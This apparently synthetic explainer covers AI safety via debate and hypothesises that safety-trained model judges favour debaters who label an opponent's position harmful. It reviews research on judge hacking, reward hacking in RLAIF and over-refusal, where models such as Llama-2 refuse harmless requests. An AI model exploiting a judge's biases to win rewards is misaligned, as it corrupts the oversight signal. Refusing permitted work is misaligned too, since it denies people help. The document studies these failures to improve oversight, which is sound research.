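# Safety-trained AI judges and debaters who call their opponents harmful

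## Debate, model judges and harmlessness training

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The method's inventors had a human judge in mind, but in much of the current research the judge is a language model, usually one that developers have trained to avoid harmful content. A debater may be able to win over such a judge by describing the opponent's position as dangerous or offensive without answering the argument for it. No published experiment seems to have tested this tactic directly. The indirect evidence comes from studies of biases in model judges, models that refuse harmless requests, how models decide moral questions, and debates in which persuasive tricks succeeded.

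### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each learns during training to raise its own chance of winning. Both debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as chess and Go programs have done.

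"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports and did not need to, because each debater had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other's case. The debaters also did not have to cover beaches, prices and rainfall. They followed one line of argument out of very many, and if both are strong and have picked their best line, the outcome is evidence about how the rest would have gone.

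Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the premise holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

Irving and colleagues tested the premise in a small experiment. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six of the image's pixels. When the six pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because this judge was easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9.

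The theory behind debate does not rule out such weak spots, because it assumes a judge that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues proved their result by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. A judge that can do only quick checks can settle questions in the class NP by checking single answers. If it watches two perfect debaters instead, it can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. Irving and colleagues worry that a real judge may be swayed by emotion. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the emotional one.

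### Language models as judges

Training a debater takes a great many verdicts, and human judges are slow and expensive. The 2018 proposal therefore included training a model to predict the human judge's decisions and using it to judge most debates. This model would not have to be as capable as the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Practice has since gone further. Researchers now often prompt a general-purpose language model to read a text and grade it, with no human verdicts to imitate, a habit that *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) traces to the need for scalable alternatives to human evaluation. A model judge can also score work for which nobody has an answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and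 trade-offs between values among such tasks. They add that using last year's model to judge the training of next year's is a natural way for AI development to proceed. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is training by trial and reward with a model handing out the rewards.)

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how a judge's verdict becomes a training reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both sides, solving a mathematics problem and then criticising the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. Each side's reward is its share of the votes, so if six of the eight go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A learning algorithm then makes the debating model more likely to produce the kind of text that earned more, while the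 judge stays unchanged. Because the reward depends only on the votes, an argument that wins through a systematic error in the judge is reinforced as much as one that wins because it is sound. Debaters can therefore learn to exploit such errors, which researchers call judge hacking.

It is not settled how well models can stand in for human judges of debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both of these model judges are older than today's leading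 models, and the topics were factual. Still, the results suggest that debates on the same topics can help one judge and mislead another.

### How models learn to avoid harm

Harmlessness training is fine-tuning that rewards a model for declining or avoiding content that people, or other models, rate as harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at Anthropic in detail.

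The harmlessness data came from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and tried to draw out abusive language or help with a crime, such as planning a bank robbery. At each turn the model offered two replies. The worker picked the more harmful one, and the other was labelled better by default. The main dataset held about 42,000 of these comparisons.

Next the team trained a separate model, called a preference model or reward model, to give any reply a single score, r. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two of them predicts which reply people would prefer:

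P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points gives reply A about an 88% chance. The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes replies to a large stock of prompts, the preference model scores each one, and the algorithm shifts the assistant towards higher-scoring replies, with a small penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Bai and colleagues also collected comparisons for helpfulness and mixed the two kinds of data. They had good reason to do so, since a preference model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other.

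Nobody in this process defined harm, and the crowdworkers followed their own intuitions. On a sample of both kinds of comparison, they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which drew on the same kind of data, calls harm a complex and subjective concept and leaves the judgment to the people comparing the texts. A preference model therefore learns a pattern in texts that certain people found objectionable, not a stated rule about who gets hurt, how badly, or compared with what. Early assistants were too cautious. Some recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, became a familiar side effect.

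Later in 2022 Anthropic replaced the human harm labels with a model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles for this. An assistant first criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies using a principle, and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. A "feedback model" then read a conversation, two possible replies and a principle, and chose between the replies. One principle was to choose the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's 182,831 choices replaced the crowdworkers' harm labels, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. Too much of this training could make the assistant "overly harsh" in answering harmful prompts, and the team reworded some principles to discourage accusatory replies.

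Much like a debate judge, the feedback model receives two texts and picks one. It chooses based on harm, whereas a debate judge is supposed to choose based on truth or usefulness. A debate judge that chose based on harm instead would make the mistake at issue here. However, the model that judges a debate is normally the finished assistant rather than the feedback model, and harmlessness training shaped what the assistant writes. Whether that training also affects which of two other writers the assistant favours is an empirical question, and much of the case for the hypothesis depends on the answer.

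Developers have also moved away from rewarding plain refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5. For prompts that touch on safety, the reward is h × s, where h scores helpfulness from 0 to 1 and s scores compliance with the content policy from 0 (a serious breach) to 1 (full compliance). A dangerous reply therefore earns nothing, and a safe but empty refusal earns little. Compared with refusal training, the method produced more helpful answers overall and safer answers to requests that could serve good or bad ends. A judge trained this way may be less likely than the assistants of 2022 to call an argument harmful because of its topic alone. But Yuan and colleagues measured replies to users, and judging someone else's argument is a different task.

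### Why questions of value are the hard case

Kenton and colleagues could tell when their judge was wrong because the mathematics problems had known answers. In the runs without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Without the answer key, the rising reward would have looked like progress. Kenton and colleagues warn that tasks involving value judgements may behave differently, since a model judge may be much worse at telling a plausible or flattering argument from a sound one in those tasks.

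In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, as the judge. They could record who won but could not compute the judge's accuracy, because the questions had no correct answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) treats this as a general limit of debate, which needs a ground truth to validate its answers, and argues that this makes it less useful in contested domains.

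Asking judges to explain their decisions may not reveal whether a bias swayed them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges assessed debates in which one side's case exploited a bias. Of the 194 explanations that the researchers coded, 13 alluded to the bias. Those 13 judges sided with the biased debater 62% of the time, about as often as the judges who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in reasoning (64%). A language model's explanations might be more or less revealing than those of human judges.

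Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, acknowledged that someone could trust it to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt it on complex moral questions. A follow-up essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), says debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. It makes a good judge better than they would be alone, but a judge who readily accepts whatever reinforces an ethical bias may become more biased, and the best strategy before that judge could be "convincing but wrong arguments". The essay was about human prejudice, but harmlessness training could also give a model judge a bias, one that its developers introduced for good reasons.

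### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a judge with harmlessness training will sometimes give the win to a debater who calls the other side's position harmful without answering the argument for it, and that debaters whose reward depends on the verdict can learn this tactic.

Suppose two debaters are arguing over whether a health service should keep a screening programme. One argues that it should end because it injures more patients than it helps, since the follow-up procedures do damage and early detection benefits few. The other replies only that this is a plan to let patients die.

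The second debater replied that ending the screening programme would let patients die. This may be true, since some people whose disease the programme would have caught might die without it. The reply could also have led to a real answer, because a death weighs more than most injuries, and a programme that injures many people but saves a few might be worth keeping. But the second debater did not argue that. It disputed none of the figures and left out the patients whom the screening itself hurts, though either policy leaves somebody worse off. A judge that weighs the two groups against each other will find that the case for ending the programme still holds, but one that reacts to talk of letting patients die much as it would to a dangerous request will pick the second debater. No answer key will contradict that verdict, so the reply will be rewarded in training.

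## What the hypothesis claims and how to measure it

The second debater in the example claimed that ending the screening programme would cause deaths, and implied that the opponent intended them. Only the claim about consequences deserves an answer and some weight in the verdict. Anyone who wants to show that an accusation misled a judge must first work out which kind it was.

### Four kinds of accusation

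A debater who wants the judge to think about harm can make a true and relevant claim about harm, a true but irrelevant one, or a false one, or can attach a label without making a specific claim. The table gives an example of each for the screening question and for a purely factual question, whether a certain lock opens without its key. For both questions, the debater is attacking the other side's answer.

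| What the debater does | Should the health service end the screening programme? | Does this lock open without its key? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a true and relevant harm claim | "Some patients whose disease the programme would have caught will die." | (no example exists) |
| Makes a true but irrelevant harm claim | "Your argument will frighten patients who are waiting for results." | "Burglars would love to hear your answer." |
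| Makes a false harm claim | "Deaths doubled in the last country that did this." (They did not.) | "Anyone who hears your answer will stop locking their doors." (They will not.) |
| Attaches a label | "That is a monstrous proposal." | "That is a dangerous answer." |

One cell is empty because the damage an answer might do is not evidence about whether a lock opens. A report that burglars had opened hundreds of these locks would be evidence, but only because it describes the locks opening, so the same report about locksmiths would be equally good evidence.

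On the lock question, a harm claim is never a good reason to change a verdict, and a researcher with the answer key can count the resulting errors. On the screening question, a judge should be open to changing its mind when it first hears that people will die, so a changed verdict proves little by itself. Telling judges to disregard harm altogether would also make them ignore harm claims that are true and relevant.

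The method that Irving and colleagues proposed works better against some of these than others. They had in mind a debater who makes a false claim, which the opponent can then disprove. A true but irrelevant claim is harder to answer, because the opponent has to admit that the argument may well frighten patients and then say that this does not matter, which can itself sound callous. If the debater only applies a label, the opponent has no claim to disprove.

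Existing lists of fallacies do not make these distinctions because they sort arguments by form. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024), for instance, defines an appeal to fear as "If negate P1, something terrible P2 will happen." A doctor who correctly warns that people will die without the programme is making an argument of that form. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to distinguishing labels from claims when it tested judges that sort chatbot replies into safe and unsafe. The study attached fixed sentences to the replies and reported separate results for sentences that added only commentary and sentences that introduced a new, disputable statement.

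There is evidence that irrelevant persuasion can sway AI judges even on factual questions. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took wrong solutions to mathematics problems and added lines such as an assurance that an expert had checked the work. All 14 model judges they tried were susceptible, and even the most resistant, GPT-4o, raised its scores by up to 4.2%. However, the added lines praised the speaker's own answer and did not accuse anyone.

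In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested personal attacks as one of ten fallacies. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly, and dropped any where the model gave in to a bare statement of the wrong answer. The model then faced up to three fallacious arguments for that wrong answer. On one set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 withstood the personal attacks 70% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 91% of the time. Both models are now old, and nobody argued for the correct answer. The arguments also drew on invented facts, which may explain GPT-4's failures in the other 30% of cases better than the personal attacks do.

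### Five premises

The hypothesis is a chain, and all of these links have to hold:

1. Harmlessness training makes a model sensitive to cues of harm, meaning words and topics that often go with harmful content.
2. The sensitivity carries over from answering requests to judging arguments.
3. It attaches to an opponent's description of a position as well as to the position's own words.
4. Rebuttal does not cancel it.
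5. Training debaters to win would lead them to the tactic.

If each link has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are true, the whole chain has about a 17% chance. The links are worth examining separately because different experiments could refute each one.

If a model reacts to alarming words as strongly before harmlessness training as after it, the training is not the cause. Accusations might still win debates, because models learn from human writing before any safety training, and people have long won arguments by accusing their opponents. The tactic would then be just as bad for debate, but changing the safety training would not help.

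Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the nearest before-and-after comparison in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They asked small models from five families multiple-choice questions, added an irrelevant cue such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested. Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times before fine-tuning and about 5,950 times after. Three other families showed the same pattern, while Qwen-2.5-7B switched more often before fine-tuning than after. So fine-tuning can make a model much easier to sway with irrelevant material. But none of the cues concerned harm, and the fine-tuning included everything that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so the result does not isolate the effect of harmlessness training.

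It is harder to guess whether the sensitivity carries over to judging. Alarming words might have similar effects in requests and debates because the same network processes both, but a judge can name a winner without writing anything harmful. A researcher could test this link by measuring how often various models refuse harmless requests and how much an accusation sways each of them as a judge. The link would look weak if the models that refuse most were no easier to sway than those that refuse least.

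The third premise requires the judge to hold an accusation's words against the position they describe, not the debater who says them. In the screening debate, the words "let patients die" are in the accuser's speech, so a judge that simply marked down any text mentioning death would punish the accuser. The premise fails if accusations have no effect or if they backfire.

A result from Zhou and colleagues should slightly lower confidence in the hypothesis. They took 300 replies that the source dataset labelled as refusals of harmful requests and added text to make them sound dangerous, such as a closing remark that requests like this can enable weapons and violence. One of these additions made a crude keyword filter misclassify the reply every time. None of the language models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed more than 2.3% of its correct verdicts. So these judges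 could usually distinguish replies that mentioned danger from replies that were dangerous. Their task was easier than a debate judge's, though, because they were asked whether the reply gave practical help to a wrongdoer, and most were told to ignore tone.

The premise about rebuttal is wrong if an accusation changes the verdict when it goes unanswered but not after the accused debater replies. The evidence on this is tentative and mixed. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors in controversial criminal cases and found that early impressions stuck and that a statement from the accused could help or hurt. Carro and colleagues' results were also mixed, since their factual debates helped one model judge and apparently misled another.

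In the same study, Carro and colleagues gave their model judges a general belief through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. Before any debate, the judges' views on the specific topic matched that belief 87% of the time. A researcher could use this method to give a judge the belief that a position is harmful, then measure how much a good rebuttal weakens it.

Training by reward can only strengthen what a debater already does occasionally, and debaters with harmlessness training may seldom accuse their opponents. In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) gave five models 97 personal attacks from American presidential debates and compared their replies with the candidates'. The candidates counterattacked 32% of the time, while the models did so 15% of the time on average, ranging from 3% for GPT-4.1 mini to 24% for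 Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers attribute this difference to safety fine-tuning, though they had no models without it for comparison.

Their models were not rewarded for winning, and such a reward could easily overcome that reluctance. Harm framing also does not require personal attacks. The bargaining program in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) is prompted to use whichever moral frame works best on its opponent, such as fairness, care or purity. The prompt forbids attacks on who the opponent is but encourages attacks on the opponent's position. A debater under the same rules could still call a position monstrous. To refute the premise, someone would have to train debaters against a judge known to favour accusations and find that the debaters do not make more of them.

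### A simple model of the verdict

Suppose debaters A and B face a judge, and write A's chances as

log-odds that A wins = merits + b × (A accuses − B accuses)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. They convert to a probability by the same formula as a lead in preference-model score, so zero means an even contest. "Merits" is A's log-odds when neither debater accuses the other. "A accuses" is 1 if A calls B's position harmful and 0 otherwise, and "B accuses" works the same way. The number b is how much an accusation raises the accuser's log-odds with this judge. It is zero if the judge ignores accusations and negative if the judge penalizes the accuser.

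Suppose A defends the screening programme and has the weaker case, so that merits are −1.0, and b is 1.2. With no accusations, A wins 27% of the time. If A accuses and B does not, the log-odds become −1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2, and A wins 55% of the time without making a new argument. If a debater's reward is its share of the judge's votes, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the accusation roughly doubles A's expected reward.

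If B accuses A just as plausibly, the two terms cancel and A is back at 27%. This is the best case for debate, because the accusations waste the judge's time but the better argument keeps its advantage.

The two sides' accusations do not cancel if only one position sounds offensive. Ending a screening programme sounds heartless and keeping one does not, even if keeping it injures more people. To allow for this, an accusation can count for less than 1 when the judge finds it less plausible. Suppose B's countercharge, that the programme hurts healthy people, has a quarter of the effect of A's accusation. The log-odds are then −1.0 + 1.2 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.1, and A wins 48% of the time. More debates on the same topic would not average this away, because the advantage always goes to the policy that sounds kinder, even if it does more harm. If B is reluctant to make a countercharge, as the models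 of Gajewska and colleagues were, A keeps even more of the advantage.

The 1.2 is only an illustration, and it is fairly high. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used a model of the same form to estimate the effect of four other rhetorical tactics on human judges at 8.6 percentage points. In an even contest, that effect corresponds to a b of about 0.35. A b of that size would raise A from 27% to 34%.

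The equation also assumes that an accusation adds a fixed amount regardless of the merits, so it mostly changes the outcome of close contests. Gajewska and colleagues instead calculate an argument's standing by multiplying its logical status by the speaker's credibility, which is either 1 or 0. A successful attack on the speaker then reduces the standing of any argument to zero, however strong it was.

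In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report data that help to choose between the two. They tested eight judges that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text, and seven ordinary language models, on pairs of answers with irrelevant cues added. For most cues, the eight judges behaved as the additive equation predicts. The cue reversed 30% of verdicts when the judge had given its original choice a probability below 60%, and 3% when that probability was above 90%.

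An emotional tone was one of the exceptions, and it overturned even confident verdicts. Since an accusation of harm is usually emotional, the additive equation may understate the accusation's effect on a strong case. Lukassen and colleagues caution that rewriting an answer in an emotional tone may also have made it less clear.

Counting wins can also miss part of the effect. Under several of the cues, the typical judge of this kind shifted its probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts without changing its verdict. Every such shift benefits a debater whose reward is a probability or a share of votes, but does little for one rewarded only for winning.

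### The direct experiment

Measuring b means changing one thing in a debate and asking the judge again. In the plain version of the screening debate, A argues for the programme without accusing anyone. In the accusing version, A adds "My opponent's plan would let innocent patients die." In a third version, A adds "Under my opponent's plan, some patients may die." Both sentences have eight words and make roughly the same claim. The gap between the plain version and the third is the effect of the claim, which may be proper on this question, and the gap between the third version and the accusing one is the effect of the framing. A fuller experiment would repeat this for false claims, irrelevant claims and bare labels, on both factual and moral questions.

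Lukassen and colleagues show why the neutral sentence matters. When they gave the judges a note saying that the assistant behind one answer was, for instance, a refugee or a woman, some verdicts changed. About as many changed when the note said it was a software engineer. The judges were reacting to the presence of any note, which would have been easy to mistake for prejudice without this control.

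The accusation also has to come sometimes from the debater with the better case and sometimes from the one with the worse case. Otherwise a bias can look like good judgment. Lukassen and colleagues attached made-up citations to answers, and the typical judge that gave probabilities became less favorable to whichever answer had one. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, but fell to 41% when it was on the better answer. Testing only the first arrangement would have suggested that fake citations improve judges' accuracy.

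Speaking order needs swapping for a similar reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, systematically favoured whoever spoke second. Order has little effect on newer models when they compare two finished answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the five 2026 language models they tested, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. In a debate, however, order also determines who can reply. An accusation in the last speech goes unanswered, so an experiment in which the accuser always spoke last would be testing accusations without rebuttal.

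Language models sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, and the experiment has to subtract these changes from those that follow an accusation. Lukassen and colleagues measured them by sending every original prompt twice. If an accusation changed 12 verdicts in 100 and repetition changed 4, they would count an excess of 8. They report a bias only when they are confident that the excess is above 5 in 100. Zhou and colleagues made a similar check and found that DeepSeek-Chat gave inconsistent replies 4.8% of the time. This was more often than any of their added sentences changed its verdicts, so they drew no conclusion about its biases.

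All of this would show whether a judge is biased, but not whether harmlessness training made it so. To test that, the experiment needs judges from one model family before and after harmlessness training. Comparing a raw model with the finished assistant would mislead, because it could credit harmlessness training with a change that came mostly from learning to be an assistant. Gupta and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its published training stages. On questions it could answer without a cue, it gave in to the cue 5.3% of the time as a raw model and 57.7% after the first round of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Raw models are also poor at following a judge's instructions.

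A cleaner design would be to fine-tune two copies of one model on the same material, but include the harmlessness data for only one. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, so this split is practical. If b is larger in the copy trained on the harmlessness data, that training is responsible.

### How many judgments it would take

The 8.6-point shift is a reasonable figure to plan around. Suppose A wins half the debates without the accusation and 58.6% with it, and that separate sets of debates go into the two arms. The usual formula for the number of judgments per arm, with an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the 5% significance level, is

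n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.586 this gives 7.84 × 0.4926 / 0.0074, or about 520 per arm.

A paired design, in which the judge sees the same debate with and without the accusation, needs a much smaller sample. Pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict twice drop out, which removes the variation between easy and hard debates. The remaining verdicts either moved towards the accuser or away, and Zhou and colleagues compared the two groups using a standard method, the exact McNemar test. The number of pairs needed is roughly 7.84 × d / (p₂ − p₁)², where d is the share of pairs whose two verdicts differ.

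Suppose 11.8% of verdicts move towards the accuser and 3.2% move away. The net shift is still 8.6 points, d is 0.15, and about 160 pairs are enough. That is 320 judgments, whereas the unpaired design needs more than 1,000. This reduction depends on the judge being fairly consistent. If its two verdicts on a debate were unrelated, half the pairs would differ and the experiment would need about 530 pairs, which is about as many judgments as the unpaired design. Current judges are more consistent than that. The five 2026 language models in the study by Lukassen and colleagues changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when they saw the same everyday question and answers again.

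Pairing is also easier with models than with people, because a model judge starts fresh with each call, while a person remembers a debate they have already read. That is a good reason to show each human judge only one debate, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did with its 369 participants.

Switching which side makes the accusation also makes the effect easier to detect. If the accusation raises A's win rate from 50% to 58.6% when A makes it and lowers it to 41.4% when B does, the two arms differ by 17.2 points, which about 130 judgments per arm would detect even without pairing. The version with no accusation is still needed, because only it can show whether the two sides' accusations are equally strong.

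These calculations leave out two things that would raise the number of judgments needed. First, they treat each judgment as independent, so 520 judgments should come from 520 different debates. Showing 20 debates to a consistent judge 26 times each would mostly measure its opinion of those 20 debates. Second, the 8.6-point shift may be optimistic, because the manipulated debates behind it were screened beforehand with six language models. A debate was kept only if it shifted at least one model towards the manipulated side and none the other way, so the human judges saw tactics that had already worked on a model. To detect a shift of 5 points, the unpaired design would need about 1,560 judgments per arm.

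### What researchers have tried so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment, or even a reduced version in which one debater calls the other's position harmful and a model judge picks the winner. That is a little surprising, since the experiment would need no new methods and would cost little apart from the specially trained pair of judges.

The most similar study is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which used tactics on either side of a debate, as described above. The tactics were long-windedness, jargon, logical fallacies and playing on first impressions. None was an accusation of harm, and the judges in the main study were people. The researchers instructed the debaters to use these tactics, so the study does not show whether debaters would learn them.

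*Debatrix* (2024), which used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to judge debates, contains the only published remark that seems to count against the hypothesis. It reports no significant ethical bias in the models' verdicts and credits their strong ethical constraints, whereas under the hypothesis those constraints would distort verdicts. But the remark is about general bias on political, social and cultural topics. A judge could be fair between causes and still give too much credit to whichever debater calls the other dangerous.

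## Why safety training can make a model react to wording

The first premise of the hypothesis is that harmlessness training can make a model sensitive to cues of harm, and over-refusal is the clearest sign of this. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Llama-2, a 2023 model, how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running program. Llama-2 answered that it could not explain how to harm any living being, "including a Python process."

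### How harmless phrases become cues

A request for help with a crime is mostly ordinary language. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as satisfied customers. Only the deception is wrong, but a model that learns to refuse the whole request gets no signal about which part was the problem, so it may also come to associate refusal with the harmless parts, such as asking for help or making a video. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless cues that remain in a harmful request after everything that directly signals harmful intent is removed.

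To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests into harmless ones with as few changes as possible, and kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o answered. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger three times, moving further from the original each time. The loosest version of the filing cabinet request was "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

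Xue and colleagues then trained small models to refuse, by minimizing

loss = α × (error on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on answering harmless requests)

A higher α puts more weight on refusing. Before this training, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training with α at 0.2, it refused 71.4% of them, but only 45.4% of the loosest rewordings. All of these requests were harmless, so resemblance to the training requests seems to have driven the refusals. Llama-2 showed a similar gap, refusing 66.9% of the triggers and 31.7% of the loosest rewordings. This is weaker evidence because Llama-2 already refused the triggers more often than the loose rewordings before this training (22.2% against 3.2%).

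The proposed fix is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use these pairs as the harmless half of the training data. With 248 such examples, the Llama-3 model refused 21.1% of a set of ordinary chat requests. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples instead, it refused 57.2%. The fix made the model only slightly less safe, since it let through 2.1% of the requests in one harmful set, compared with none with the general-purpose examples and 84.6% before training. But the model still refused more of the chat requests than the 5% it refused before training.

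The model that learned from general-purpose examples also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems. These problems have little in common with requests for help with a crime, so shared phrases can hardly explain all the refusals. The model seems to have learned to refuse nearly everything. No developer would release such a model, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it has a strong effect in a finished assistant.

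The experiment also did not test the kind of wording that matters in a debate. It tested refusal triggers, which are the words left over once the alarming ones are removed, but an accusation such as "let patients die" is made up of alarming words. If a phrase about office documents can become a cue for refusal, words about death presumably can too, as "kill" did for Llama-2. But such words also appear in many harmless texts that a model is trained on, and nobody has measured the net effect of these two influences on how a model responds to an accusation.

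### The pull of repeated refusals

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, look for the cause in the training updates instead of the phrases. Each training example produces a gradient, a list of numbers used to update the model's parameters. Harmful requests vary, but refusals are repetitive, so in Llama-2-7B the gradients from harmful requests were much alike and their effects added up. The gradients from harmless requests varied more.

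Take a harmless prompt that looks risky, and let m be the log-probability that the model refuses it minus the log-probability that it gives the right answer. One small training step on harmful requests changes m by roughly

change in m ≈ η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful

Here η is the step size and g_harmful is the average gradient from the harmful requests. g_refuse is the gradient the harmless prompt would produce if the training data paired it with a refusal, and g_help is the gradient it would produce if paired with a helpful answer. The dot product is larger the more two gradients point the same way. Chen and colleagues found that g_harmful was more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, which tends to make the change positive. Learning to refuse requests for help robbing a bank can therefore make a model more likely to refuse a harmless question, even if every training example is labeled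 correctly.

They also plotted the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it reads, in two dimensions. At layer 13 of 32, the risky-looking harmless prompts were visibly distinct from the harmful ones, but the two groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. This suggests that partway through, the model still has the information it needs to tell them apart. However, the activations have thousands of dimensions, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable.

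When the model trains on a harmless prompt that looks risky, their remedy, called GOAL, removes the part of the update that lies along the main refusal directions. It also pushes the two groups' activations apart. On a hard set of harmless prompts, GOAL raised the share that Llama-2-7B answered from 26% to 77%, with little change in how the model handled harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on similar examples reached 66%, so most of that gain came from showing the model such prompts with good answers. On Gemma-7B, though, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%.

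In both accounts, refusal spreads from harmful requests to harmless ones that resemble them, and both remedies train the model to answer those harmless requests. Xue and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the harmless examples and the triggers, which better examples should correct. But Chen and colleagues expect some tendency to refuse to remain even with the right examples, and their Gemma result supports this. Both studies used only small, old models.

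### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that look harmful but are not. XSTest (2024) contains 250 handwritten prompts of this kind, along with unsafe prompts of matching structure, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. OR-Bench (2024) has more than 80,000 automatically generated ones, including a hard subset that strong models tended to refuse. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models have largely solved XSTest but still refuse prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset.

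The over-refusal rate depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. Xue and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and found that Llama-2-7B refused 4.9% of the hard OR-Bench prompts before further training. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 assess the replies and found that the same model failed to comply with about 74% of the hard prompts. The two tests may not have used identical prompts, but with a gap this wide, rates from different studies should not be compared.

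Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the same procedure. Two judge models classified each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The table gives the rates for eight of the models, based on classifications by the main judge, Llama-3.3-70B.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts, OR-Bench | Refused harmless prompts, XSTest | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts, OR-Bench |
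|---|---|---|---|
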